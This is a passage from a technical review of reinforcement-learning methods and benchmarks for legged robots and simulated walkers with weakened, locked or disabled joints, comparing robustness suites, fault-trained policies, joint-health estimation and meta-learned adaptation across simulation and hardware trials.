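Glossop and colleagues then added random noise during training. PPO and RAP generally did best in tests after training with little or no noise. Heavy training noise helped slightly when the test noise was also heavy and acted on the dynamics. Extending PPO's training from one million to two million steps did not remove the disadvantage of training with noise.

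In the action-robust experiments of 2019, by contrast, training against an adversary improved most results. Some of that gain may have come from better exploration. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat the DDPG baseline even when Tessler and colleagues switched off all other exploration noise. A method that explores more can find a better gait, which may score higher on a heavier robot even if training did not specifically prepare it for the extra weight.

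SAC's random variations also differ from a dead joint. They change from step to step and centre on the policy's usual commands, so they average out over a stride, whereas a dead joint causes the same loss throughout. Training noise probably helps most with faults that resemble it, so it probably helps less with a dead joint.

Results from the behaviour foundation models suggest that a varied set of policies is useful only with a good way to choose among them. FB-IL had access to the same family of policies as RBFM-Heavy and still chose fragile ones. In a test of a two-legged robot performing flips with stiff joints, Agrawal and colleagues found no clear difference between the methods after pretraining on 100,000 steps of experience, but a consistent difference after a million. An experiment measures adaptation as well as robustness if the agent tries several skills after the fault and keeps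 the one that works.

### Ready-made robustness suites

Research groups often build their own disturbances, which makes results hard to compare. Zouitine and colleagues released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) in 2024 to standardise them. It has six MuJoCo tasks, including Ant and HalfCheetah, and can change physical parameters or apply outside forces. The goal is to maximise return in the worst case, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average over many versions of the environment, even if the policy does badly in a few.

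*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lists parameter ranges from a 2022 protocol that RRLS also draws on. A selection shows what they cover:

| Robot | Parameter | Normal value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 |
| Ant | Front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Back thigh mass | 1.53 | 0.1–3.0 |
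| Hopper | Friction | 1.0 | 0.1–3.0 |

Some of these changes are extreme. The Ant's leg part, at its heaviest setting, has more than three times the normal mass of the whole robot. But a motor on a heavy leg still responds to commands, so these ranges do not represent a paralysed joint.

The 2025 benchmark by Akgül and colleagues uses "slippery" floors with friction values from 0.5 to 4.0. If their HalfCheetah started from the same normal value of 0.4, all fifteen floors gave it more grip than the standard one. The table's range goes down to 0.1, a quarter of normal, so it includes floors that are slippery in the everyday sense.

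*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance across more than sixty tasks. The suite can alter what the policy observes, the action it sends or the environment. The changes can be random, adversarial, internal to the robot or external, and can occur at every step or once per episode. Joint failure is not one of these categories, although Gu and colleagues mention a malfunctioning leg as a threat to robots whose body parts have separate controllers. The default noise options do not mask individual commands, but an experimenter could use the action disturbance to mask one and so simulate a dead joint.

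*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes both suites as young and not yet widely adopted. Newer benchmarks also tend to use mild actuator faults. In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a simulated human body with 416 muscles in MuJoCo and vary muscle force by up to 20%. Their score is the area under the curve of success rate against disturbance size. A gradual decline therefore scores higher than a sudden collapse, but the score also depends on basic skill. One controller that imitates human motion failed to climb stairs even with no muscle disturbance, so the stair test could not show how much such disturbances would reduce its success.

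### Twelve dead joints on a quadruped

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topology*, tested complete motor failure at each of the twelve leg joints of a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. However, they had also trained the policies on such faults, giving one randomly chosen joint zero torque with a probability of 30%. The study therefore compares how well different networks perform after such training, and does not measure robustness to an unfamiliar fault.

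Their method, MS-PPO, builds the robot's left-right symmetry into the policy. If *g* mirrors the robot, the policy π has to satisfy

π(*g o*) = *g* π(*o*)

so a mirrored observation *o* always produces the mirrored action. A policy that learns to walk with a dead front left calf joint then also knows how to walk with a dead front right one. This reduces the twelve failures to six distinct problems. The network also follows the robot's skeleton, passing information between neighbouring body parts.

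In simulation, the robot had to walk forward at 1 metre per second with one dead joint. Wei and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and averaged the rewards over the four legs. The last column is the average of their three figures, which is the mean over all twelve joints.

| Method | Hip | Thigh | Calf | All joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.9 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| PPO with hard symmetry only | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
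| PPO with mirrored training data | 7.9 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| PPO with skeleton only | 5.0 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| MS-PPO | 8.4 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 7.7 |

MS-PPO had the best scores for hip and calf failures, but ordinary PPO with mirrored training data did slightly better over all twelve joints. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the reported spread, which for calf failures was 2.3 for MS-PPO and 2.5 for PPO with mirrored data. MS-PPO has a clearer advantage in size, with about a third as many parameters. Calf failures were the hardest for almost every method, which agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that a limp calf caused more falls than a limp hip.

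The policy with hard symmetry only comes closest to being tested on unseen faults. In training, its matching left and right joints failed together, but in testing it faced single failures and did badly. Its poor score cannot be attributed to the unfamiliar faults alone, because only one of its three training runs succeeded.

Wei and colleagues repeated the test on a physical Go2 with a disabled rear right calf joint. MS-PPO walked steadily forward, while the other policies veered off or could not keep walking. In another demonstration, the damaged robot still walked steadily while leading a second robot that could drag on it or push it off course. The hardware tests covered only one of the twelve joints, but calf joints caused the most trouble in simulation.

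## Tests of policies trained on many faults

A policy can also prepare for faults by training with them. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a fault at random, for example a joint and the torque capacity it keeps, and the policy has to walk with that body until the episode ends. Training maximises the return averaged over the faults:

max over *θ* of E_fault [ E_episode [ sum of rewards ] ]

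where *θ* stands for the network's weights. The researcher then freezes the weights and tests the policy on damaged robots. Many of these policies receive a short history of observations and commands as input, so their behaviour can change soon after a failure although their weights stay the same.

How hard such a test is depends on how the test faults relate to the training faults. Suppose a policy has trained with one joint at a time at 50% to 100% torque capacity:

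- A test at 70% repeats the training faults and shows how well the policy learned them.
- A test at 20%, or with two weak joints, uses harsher values of the same fault. The policy has to extend what it learned, perhaps by shifting more load to healthy joints.
- A test with a locked joint introduces a new kind of fault. No command moves the joint, so a habit of sending larger commands is useless.

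A high score at 70% is weak evidence that a policy can cope with a locked joint, although papers often describe success in any of these tests as robustness or generalisation.

### Random faults on the Ant

Random faults in training do not always make a policy more robust. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) trained the Ant with PPO and weakened one randomly chosen leg in each episode. In the simplest version, they drew the leg's strength *k* uniformly between 0 and 1.5. They tested the policy on a healthy robot and on robots with *k* between 0 and 0.5, using five seeds and 100 trials per seed. On both the healthy and the damaged robots, it earned less reward and walked a shorter distance than a policy trained only on the healthy robot.

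The range of *k* may explain part of this. A third of the draws fell in the range of the damage test, and another third made the leg stronger than normal, a condition neither test included. The policy also had no estimate of the damage, so it had to find one gait that worked whichever leg was affected and whatever its strength.

Okamoto and colleagues got better results by controlling the order of the faults. Their "hard-to-easy" curriculum starts with a dead leg and raises *k* by 0.01 whenever the average return passes a threshold, which then rises to that average. With the printed settings, both ends of the range for *k* start at zero and move together, so training uses one value of *k* at a time and reaches full strength after 100 increases. This order worked better than the more usual easy-to-hard order, and policies trained with the adaptive curriculum earned more reward and travelled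 farther than those trained with conventional methods. A gait learned while any leg may be dead cannot depend on a particular leg, so it probably still works as the legs regain strength.

The researchers also stopped paying the Ant's healthy bonus to fallen robots, which led to more active walking in preliminary runs.

The loss of healthy performance that Okamoto and colleagues saw with uniform draws doesn't appear in every study. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with locked joints averaged 0.57 metres per second before a joint locked, against 0.55 for one trained without locks. Both exceeded the target of 0.5, so fault training didn't visibly reduce speed, though it may have increased energy use. Their policy receives a summary of the last 50 observations, about one second of movement, and can use different gaits for healthy and damaged bodies. That may be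 why the healthy robot didn't slow down, but the two studies also differ in robot, simulator and fault.

### The advantage of knowing which joint failed

Researchers can measure how much a diagnosis would help a policy by telling it which fault is present. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, trained HalfCheetah on 18 combinations, each pairing one of six joint failures with one of three torso masses. One agent received the identity of the failed joint, and another received only the current state. The uninformed agent's return was much lower throughout training. Every combination included a failed joint, so the experiment did not measure performance with all joints working.

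A third agent kept a list of six probabilities, one per joint, which started equal and changed with each observed movement. The update is Bayes' rule:

new *b*(*j*) = *b*(*j*) *L*(*j*) / sum over *i* of *b*(*i*) *L*(*i*)

where *b*(*j*) is the probability that joint *j* has failed and *L*(*j*) is how likely the observed movement would be in that case. If a movement is eight times as likely with a dead back foot as with any other dead joint, the probability for the back foot rises from 1/6 to 8/13, or 62%. A second such movement raises it to 93%.

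The agent trained with the exact joint performed worse when Xu and colleagues added noise to its beliefs about the fault at test time. Their own method therefore trains against the worst beliefs within a set distance of the inferred ones. The resulting agent was more robust to noise and also reached a higher return in training than the agent trained with the exact joint. Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute the higher return to the disturbed beliefs helping the agent escape a mediocre gait. Increasing the distance improved robustness up to 0.2, but training became unstable from 0.25.

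Liu and colleagues used privileged information in a different way. Their teacher network has access to the simulator's hidden state, including a flag for the locked joint, and compresses it into eight numbers, *z*. A student network estimates the same numbers, *ẑ*, from past observations. During training, the policy receives the blend

*z*′ = *α ẑ* + (1 − *α*) *z*

with *α* rising from 0 to 1. The policy thus learns to walk with accurate information and later gets used to the student's errors. With the same number of simulated steps, this earned a higher return than training the teacher first and having the student copy it afterwards.

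### Estimating the health of each joint

The methods above identify a failed joint or compress the robot's condition into numbers without a fixed meaning. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, instead estimate how much control each joint retains. The robot's condition is a health vector *h* with one number per joint, from 1 for a healthy joint to 0 for a disabled one. Each control step during training runs as follows:

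1. The program joins the last ten pairs of observations and commands with the current observation into one long list.
2. HealthNet, a neural network, converts the list into an estimate *ĥ* with a number between 0 and 1 for each joint.
3. The policy receives the current observation and *ĥ*, and outputs its commands *a*.
4. The simulator multiplies each command by the joint's true health and moves the robot.
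5. The reward goes to the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the true health serves as the correct answer for HealthNet.

HealthNet minimises the mean squared error over the *J* joints:

*L*_h = (1/*J*) × sum over *j* of (*ĥ*_j − *h*_j)²

Suppose a robot has six joints, one with health 0.5 and five with health 1. If HealthNet outputs 0.6 for the weak joint, 0.9 for one healthy joint and 1 for the rest, the loss is (0.01 + 0.01)/6, or about 0.003. The policy also uses *ĥ* during training, so it learns to walk with an imperfect estimate. At test time the true values are unavailable, and the controller runs only steps 1 to 3.

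The estimate of a joint's health depends on what the policy commands. At health 0.5, a command of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and the weaker movement reveals the fault. A command of zero stays zero at any health, so a policy that stops using a weak joint also stops producing evidence about it. The policy could therefore miss a joint's recovery during an episode, but the main tests kept the health values fixed.

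The experiments cover four robots. The planar Walker, which has six motors, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite. The Go2 and the two-legged Cassie each have twelve controlled joints and walk in Isaac Lab, another simulator. The Panda is a robot arm with seven joints. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each robot, used three seeds, and set damaged joints to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.

The method was compared with two baselines. The first was a controller trained without faults. The second was trained on the same faults as the method, with the same algorithm, network size and training budget, but without HealthNet or a health estimate. The table gives average returns under damage.

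| Task | Trained without faults | Trained on faults, no health estimate | With health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, run | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Walker, walk backwards | 489 | 589 | 736 |
| Walker, run backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
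| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |

Training on faults alone raised Walker's walking return by about 1% and its backward running return by 30%. Adding the health estimate raised returns by a further 21% to 39% on the four Walker tasks. The paper's headline gains, such as 250% for Cassie on flat ground, are relative to the controller trained without faults. Relative to the fault-trained baseline, the Cassie gain is 209%. On the arm's cube-stacking task, fault training alone lowered the success rate from 12.2% to 11.1%, while the full method reached 27.4%.

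The method's relative gain over the fault-free controller grew with the number of damaged joints. For Walker, it rose from 30% with one damaged joint to 62% with three. For Cassie, it rose from 42% with one or two damaged joints to 928% with six to eight. The last figure is so large partly because the fault-free controller's return was only 3.94, compared with 40.50 for the method. The method did no better than the fault-free controller in about 8% of Walker's conditions and 16% of Cassie's.

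The faults on Go2 and Cassie are also milder than "disabled joint" suggests. Their policies command target angles as offsets from a default pose, and the fault scales the offset:

*q*_target = *q*_default + *s* (*h* × *a*)

At zero health the joint goes stiff instead of limp, so these results do not show how either robot performs with a paralysed joint. Walker's results are better evidence about paralysis if its commands are torques, as in the framework's torque-control formula.

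Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Performance relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| One overall health number instead of one per joint | 82.3% |
| Policy does not receive the health estimate | 74.6% |
| No faults in training | 70.1% |
| No HealthNet | 65.4% |

The drop to 82.3% supports estimating each joint separately, because an overall number does not show where the damage is. The paper gives a single percentage for each version, with no measure of spread and no breakdown by task, so small differences between rows are weak evidence. It also gives no separate scores for healthy robots. Zhang and colleagues ran Walker without damage but left those cases out of the reported averages, so any loss of performance the method causes in a healthy robot remains unknown.

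### A separate network for each fault

A policy that receives the fault as an input still has to store every gait in the same weights. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate expert for each fault, a part of the network that runs only when a fault detector selects it. All the experts share an encoder that processes the observations. With four experts, the robot stores four sets of expert weights but runs only one at a time, which keeps the computation per step low.

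Turrisi and colleagues trained a simulated Go2 for four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. With two failed hind legs, the robot has to drag its body along the ground. They compared the experts with a single PPO network on 8,192 simulated robots. The two scored about the same without a fault, and the experts' advantage grew as the damage got worse. Dragging and trotting have little in common, so it makes sense that separate weights help most when both hind legs fail.

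The smallest experts, with hidden layers of 32 units, performed about as well as a single network with hidden layers of 128. This comparison favours the experts somewhat, because each expert is a network of the stated size and together they have more weights than one such network. The paper does not state whether the single network received the detector's output. If it didn't, part of the experts' advantage may come from the detector's information about the fault.

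The experts and the single fault-trained network scored equally on the healthy robot, so using experts sacrificed little or no performance there. Neither policy had trained only on healthy robots, so these scores don't measure any performance lost through fault training itself. The experts also need more data, because each learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues ran more than 16,384 simulated robots at once, about 4,096 per condition, and expect the need for data to grow with the number of faults. They tested only the four training conditions, so it is unclear which expert would suit an unfamiliar fault.

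### Harsher damage in the "crippled" tasks

The "crippled" MuJoCo tasks were designed to test policies on damage outside the training range. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) used a version of HalfCheetah in which one randomly chosen motor stops working. Across their tasks, they ran "moderate" tests, with conditions fairly close to training, and "extreme" tests, with conditions further from it.

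Their method compresses recent movements and commands into a context vector *z*. Two networks then use *z* to predict the next state from the current one, and the current state from the next. Training minimises the combined error:

*L* = *L*_forward + *β L*_backward

where *β* weights the backward prediction. To predict well in both directions, *z* has to carry information about the body, such as a dead motor. Lee and colleagues used *z* mainly for planning, but also gave it to a PPO policy as an extra input, and the policy generalised better than PPO with other kinds of context.

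Guo, Gong and Tao (2022), in *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, later questioned how well *z* captures the environment. On a pendulum task, they found that the vectors from different environments did not form clear clusters. They added a loss that makes vectors from the same environment more alike, which reduced prediction errors. The pendulum task does not involve disabled joints, so the clustering result is only indirect evidence about crippled walkers.

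In 2024, Yu, Dunion and colleagues (*Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*) extended the crippled tasks to four robots. They trained the context network to distinguish high-return attempts from low-return ones on the same body, so that the context would indicate which way of moving works. The table shows the damage and the average return over five seeds for SaTESAC, one of their two new agents.

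| Robot | Damage in training | Damage in moderate test | Damage in extreme test | Return: training, moderate, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None or one leg | One leg | Two legs | 2,638, 2,379, 2,131 |
| HalfCheetah | Front-leg joint | Back-leg joint | Any two joints | 4,328, 1,143, 1,540 |
| Hopper | None | None | One joint | 3,391, 3,262, 1,839 |
| Walker | Right leg | Right leg | Left leg | 10,389, 8,387, 4,280 |

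The same agent without the new loss did about as well on Hopper in training but scored only 722 in the extreme test. On the Ant, it scored 1,048 in the extreme test, about half of SaTESAC's score. Yu and colleagues observed that the Ant learned to roll when three or four of its legs worked, and to walk on two legs when only two worked.

HalfCheetah scored higher in the extreme test than in the moderate one, although scores varied widely between seeds. This may be because the moderate test puts the fault in the back leg, where the agent had never trained with one. In the extreme test, twelve of the fifteen possible pairs of faulty joints include at least one front joint, where the agent had trained with faults. Walker's extreme damage also differs from training more in location than in severity, because its two legs have the same joints. A policy with built-in symmetry, like the one Wei and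 colleagues tested, might perform no worse with damage to the left leg than to the right.

These returns combine the effect of a dead joint with the effects of body mass and joint damping, which change at the same time. For the Ant and HalfCheetah, mass and damping vary between 0.75 and 1.25 times normal in training, and between 0.2 and 1.8 times normal in the extreme test. A change in mass alone could lower the return. Testing the same dead joints at normal mass would separate the effect of the joint from that of mass.

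### From weak joints to locked ones

Zhong and colleagues tested a new kind of fault, locked joints, on the Go2 with an arm. Training used only weakened torque according to the main text of their paper, but "primarily" weakened torque according to an appendix, so locked joints may not have been entirely new to the policy. Training drew each weakened joint's torque capacity from 0% to 25%, so the tests at 10% and 0% were within the training range.

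The fault estimator takes five observations and outputs the probability of a fault in each of the twelve leg joints. For the first 3,000 training iterations, the leg policy received the true faults, because the estimator's early guesses would have disrupted the policy's learning. In a simulated demonstration, the estimator identified each new fault within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three commands. Unlike HealthNet, it doesn't estimate how much strength a faulty joint has left.

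A second module uses these probabilities to limit how far the body leans toward a damaged leg when the arm reaches for something. In one reaching task, with the front left calf joint at 25% of its torque capacity, the module reduced that leg's share of the load from 30% to 20%.

The next table gives the share of simulated trials in which the robot stayed upright, averaged over six joints. Robo-Duet is an existing controller without fault handling.

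| Fault in the test | Robo-Duet | Leg policy without fault estimate | Full controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% torque capacity | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| 0% torque capacity | 29% | 53% | 81% |
| Locked joint | 56% | 76% | 91% |

Robo-Duet also did better with locked joints than with limp ones, so the full controller scored high under locks partly because they are an easier fault. The comparison within the bottom row is more informative, because it shows that the fault estimate raised survival under locks by 15 percentage points. The estimator therefore helped with locked joints even though it was trained mainly on weak ones. Both kinds of joint fail to follow commands, which may be enough for the estimator to recognise the fault.

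Some of these training programmes also vary the floor. Liu and colleagues randomise ground friction, and Zhong and colleagues' leg policy receives an estimate of friction and bounciness based on the last 30 observations. Neither study reports results by friction level, so their success with joint faults does not show that the policies can handle slippery floors.

### Trials on physical robots

The physical trials use four-legged robots whose policies command joint angles. They show that controllers trained on simulated faults can work on hardware without further training, but they do not validate scores on Ant or HalfCheetah.

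Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, on a Unitree A1. Each run lasted up to 20 seconds, and the table shows how much of that time the robot survived.

| Lock | Trained on locks | Trained without locks | Built-in controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, by software | 100% | 100% | – |
| Thigh, by software | 100% | 20% | – |
| Calf, by software | 100% | 5% | – |
| Calf, by 3D-printed part | 100% | 35% | 0% |

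The perfect scores are higher than the simulated results, where the fault-trained robot survived 56.5% of the time on average and the other robot 44.7%. The simulation included slopes and obstacles, and this small robot struggled with obstacles even when its joints were healthy. There, a quarter of the fault-trained robots fell within about two seconds of the lock. The hardware result is therefore stronger evidence that fault training helps than it is for any particular survival rate. Liu and colleagues also locked several joints at once, a harsher fault than any in training, and the robot still moved forward.

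Zhong and colleagues ran 180 physical trials in which the robot picked an object off the ground and placed it on a table. The results below combine trials at three table heights.

| Fault | Stayed upright | Placed the object |
|---|---|---|
| Partly weakened joint | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Joint without torque | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked joint | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

In the hardware trials, the locked joint was the hardest fault, but in simulation it was easier than a joint without torque. The choice of joint may explain the difference. In the trials that Zhong and colleagues describe, the locked joint was a calf, the joint without torque was a thigh, and the partly weakened joint was a hip. Calf faults were also the hardest in simulation. The highest table, at 90 centimetres, caused most of the falls because the robot had to tilt its body steeply upward. No other controller was tested,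 so the trials show that the system works on hardware but not how much the fault estimator or the posture module contributed.

Turrisi and colleagues demonstrated their experts on a physical Go2 but did not report how many trials they ran. The robot crossed rocky ground with all four legs, returned over flat ground on its front legs with both hind legs switched off, and then crossed the rocks again on three legs.

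## Tests of agents that adapt after the fault begins

A policy trained on many faults keeps its weights fixed during the test. Other agents adapt after the fault begins by changing the policy's weights, a learned model of how the body moves, or the plan for the next second or so. Their results mean little unless readers know how much experience the agent collects before the test and how much it can use between the fault and scoring. A slow learner may beat a fast one when both get a thousand attempts but lose when both get three.

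Many of these agents use meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly. Unlike ordinary training, it optimises the weights to work well after a small update on fresh data.

### Two legs that weaken over seven episodes

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) introduced gradual paralysis as a test in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, and Akgül and colleagues borrowed the idea for their 2025 benchmark. In the original test, a six-legged MuJoCo robot earns reward in proportion to its speed in a fixed direction. The experimenters pick two legs and multiply the torque at their joints by a factor that falls in equal steps from 1 in the first episode to 0 in the seventh.

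Six legs give 15 possible pairs. The agents trained on 12 of them and were tested on the other three: the two front legs, the two middle legs and the two back legs. Every leg had already gone limp in training alongside four of the other five, so the test measures adaptation to a new combination of familiar faults.

The meta-learning agent starts from weights *θ* and updates them with data from the current episode. With a single step, the rule is

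*φ* = *θ* − *α* ∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*)

where *L*ᵢ is the negative of the return in episode *i*, ∇*L*ᵢ is the direction in which the weights would increase it fastest, and *α* is the step size. Training chooses *θ* and *α* so that the new weights *φ* do well in episode *i* + 1, when the legs are weaker still. Data collected at 50% torque capacity thus prepare the policy for 33%. The actual agent takes three such steps, each with its own learned size. It starts again from *θ* every time, because training became unstable when each update built on the last.

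During the test, the robot experiences each torque level only once, and it moves with the updated policy instead of the starting one. The algorithm corrects for this by giving more weight to attempts that the starting policy would have been more likely to produce. It also reuses up to three past episodes.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared this agent with three others trained on the same 12 pairs:

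- a policy that does not adapt
- RL², a recurrent network with fixed weights that observes its rewards and carries its memory through all seven episodes
- "tracking", which continues ordinary PPO updates during the test

In the first episode, with all legs healthy, the meta-learned policy did worse than the others. It caught up after one or two episodes and was far ahead in the sixth and seventh. It started slowly because training optimises the starting weights for how well they perform after an update. Tracking never did better than the policy without adaptation and sometimes did worse. Each result combines 50 repeats of the seven episodes, not 50 training runs.

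Tracking had only one episode of data at each torque level, whereas the paper gives a batch size of 8,000 episodes for PPO in training. A second experiment in the same paper varied the number of episodes on a different task, in which simulated robots wrestle against opponents that keep improving. With three episodes per round, the meta-learned agents usually did best. With more than 50, tracking learned to compete with the opponents, while the meta-learned agent performed about the same at 3 episodes as at 90. The meta-learned agent takes only three steps from a fixed starting point, so it cannot make much use of extra data. Tracking might well do better on the six-legged robot too if it had 50 episodes at each torque level.

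The method also needs each change to help predict the next. In the wrestling task, training reached non-negative rewards only when the opponent changed by at most four learning steps at a time. If a leg drops from full torque to none between two episodes, earlier changes do not help predict the drop, and the seven-episode schedule does not test this case.

### A model of the body that updates at every step

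*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) shortened the time for adaptation from episodes to steps. Its agent chooses commands with a planner rather than a policy network. The planner searches for commands that should work well according to a learned model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command. One version of the agent, GrBAL, adapts by updating the model's weights, and the other, ReBAL, relies on the memory of a recurrent network.

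On HalfCheetah with a dead joint, GrBAL goes through the following cycle for every command:

1. It measures the model's average squared error *E* in predicting the last 32 steps.
2. It takes one step that reduces this error, *θ*′ = *θ* − *ψ* ∇*E*(*θ*), where *ψ* is the step size.
3. It samples 2,500 sequences of 15 commands and predicts the outcome of each with *θ*′.
4. It averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with a higher predicted reward, and sends the first command.
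5. It discards *θ*′ and goes back to *θ*.

Meta-training chooses *θ* so that *θ*′ predicts the next 32 steps well. GrBAL resets its weights to *θ* after every command, so it keeps no lasting record of the fault and adapts again each time from the latest 32 steps (16 on the Ant).

In the main comparison, every method had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience before the test. Some tests disabled a HalfCheetah joint or an Ant leg that had always worked in training. Others made a change mid-episode, either moving the failure from one HalfCheetah joint to another or crippling a leg of a healthy Ant. GrBAL and ReBAL beat the other learned methods in both kinds of test, and GrBAL usually did better than ReBAL.

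One baseline tested how much meta-training contributed by applying the same kind of update step to an ordinary model that had not been trained for such updates. It handled unfamiliar joints and legs better than a frozen model did, but handled faults that began mid-episode worse. GrBAL also outperformed a frozen model trained on unlimited data from the test environment when an Ant leg failed mid-episode. A frozen model probably has to compromise between the healthy and the crippled body, however much data it is trained on.

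The ranking changes when agents get more experience before the test. After about two days of experience, MAML-RL, which meta-learns a policy instead of a model, roughly matched GrBAL on HalfCheetah and beat it on the crippled Ant. Nagabandi and colleagues describe this as 1,000 times more data, but two days is only 16 to 32 times as long as 1.5 to 3 hours, so the exact ratio is unclear. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) reports that PPO and SAC also outperform GrBAL and ReBAL on comparable fault tasks, and attributes this to model-based methods tending to level off at a lower return. It also criticises meta-training for needing a range of practice faults, which may not resemble the eventual fault.

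GrBAL also worked on a physical robot with little training data. Nagabandi and colleagues drove a small six-legged robot at random for about 30 minutes on each of three surfaces and trained a model on the recordings. On those surfaces, GrBAL followed paths about as well as a frozen model. When the robot was missing a leg, a condition not in the training data, GrBAL followed paths much more closely than either the frozen model or a model without meta-training.

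### An Ant whose disabled leg keeps changing

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2020) used a harder version of the Ant test in *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization*. A random leg is disabled, reportedly with a new random choice every 15 seconds, and the agent cannot observe which one. Their method, M3PO, learns a model and a policy, and each receives a summary of recent steps from a recurrent network. The policy trains on imagined experience that the model generates.

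The imagined runs branch off from real ones and work best when they last a single step. Hiraoka and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between the model's predicted return and the real return, and the bound tends to grow as the imagined runs get longer. Their experimental results were mostly consistent with this.

M3PO's weights are fixed during each evaluation, so it adapts to a new leg failure through its summary of recent steps, as the policies trained on many faults do. The comparison is mainly about how much training each method needs before the test. Within 200,000 training steps, M3PO learned faster than both PEARL, which infers a summary of the current task for its policy, and the method of Nagabandi and colleagues, whose returns were poor and did not improve with more data. Each result averages six training runs. With 2.5 to 5 million steps, PEARL overtook the original M3PO on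 three of the six tasks, but not on the crippled Ant.

In the Ant task, the leg failures used in training and testing come from the same set, so the task measures how well an agent adapts when a fault it has trained on occurs without warning. It does not show how the agent would handle the failure of a leg that had never failed in training.

### A dead joint that moves twice in twelve seconds

*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026; not the HealthNet team) compares eleven learned models on HalfCheetah. The robot has to run forward for 240 planning steps, or 12 simulated seconds, with one joint always lacking torque. At steps 40 and 140, the failure moves to a different joint, and the agent is not told which one. The back thigh never fails.

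Each model receives a history of the last 64 steps, but GrBAL adapts to only the last 16, and some models use only the current state. Before the scored run begins, 64 steps of preset commands fill the history. After each switch, data from the old fault stays in the history for 64 steps, so the history is partly or wholly out of date for 128 of the 240 commands. For a model that uses the full history, more than half the run therefore tests the transition between faults.

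All eleven models use the same planner, the cross-entropy method. For each command, it works as follows:

1. It draws 500 random sequences of 30 commands, covering 1.5 seconds.
2. The model predicts the resulting motion, and the planner scores each sequence by forward speed minus 0.05 times the squared commands.
3. It keeps the 50 best sequences and moves the distribution it draws from toward them.
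4. It repeats these steps until it has done five rounds, then sends the first command of the average sequence.

One command thus requires 2,500 predicted sequences, the same number as GrBAL used on HalfCheetah in 2018, but each is twice as long.

The new model, ε-WM, combines the predictions of three networks and corrects them with its own recent errors. It stores part of the correction in a fast state *F*, which follows

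*F* ← 0.8 *F* + 0.2 *u*

where *u* depends on the latest prediction error. Without new errors, *F* loses half its size in about three steps, so the effect of a brief bump soon fades. A slow state has no such decay and builds up when errors persist, as they do with a dead joint. A third memory shifts weight toward whichever of the three networks fits the current body best. None of this involves gradient steps during the test.

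Zhang and colleagues ran 48 test episodes with each of five training seeds. ε-WM had the highest average return, 93.1, and the other models' returns are calculated from the published margins. The table lists seven of the eleven models. Prediction error is a standardised average over horizons of up to 40 steps, measured on separate HalfCheetah data with joint failures, and lower is better.

| Model | How it responds to a fault | Prediction error | Average return |
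|---|---|---|---|
| ε-WM | Fast and slow corrections | 0.124 | 93.1 |
| MOLe | Gradient steps and a set of stored models | 0.204 | 79.3 |
| ReBAL | Recurrent memory | 0.166 | 71.2 |
| MLP | No adaptation; uses only the current state | 0.195 | 67.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | No adaptation; uses only the current state | 0.192 | 59.9 |
| GrBAL | One gradient step | 0.210 | 58.2 |
| MTS3 | Slow variable that updates at intervals | 0.208 | −11.9 |

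ε-WM's lead in return is less certain than its lead in prediction. The 95% interval for its advantage in return includes zero for six of the ten rival models, whereas its prediction error was lower than every rival's in all five seeds.

The returns also correspond to slow movement. A return of 93.1 over 240 steps is 0.39 points per step. The control cost subtracts at most 0.25 points per step, because it excludes commands to the dead joint, so the robot's average speed was between 0.39 and 0.64 metres per second. If control costs were equal, ε-WM's lead of 13.8 points over MOLe would mean that its robot travelled about 0.7 metres farther in 12 seconds.

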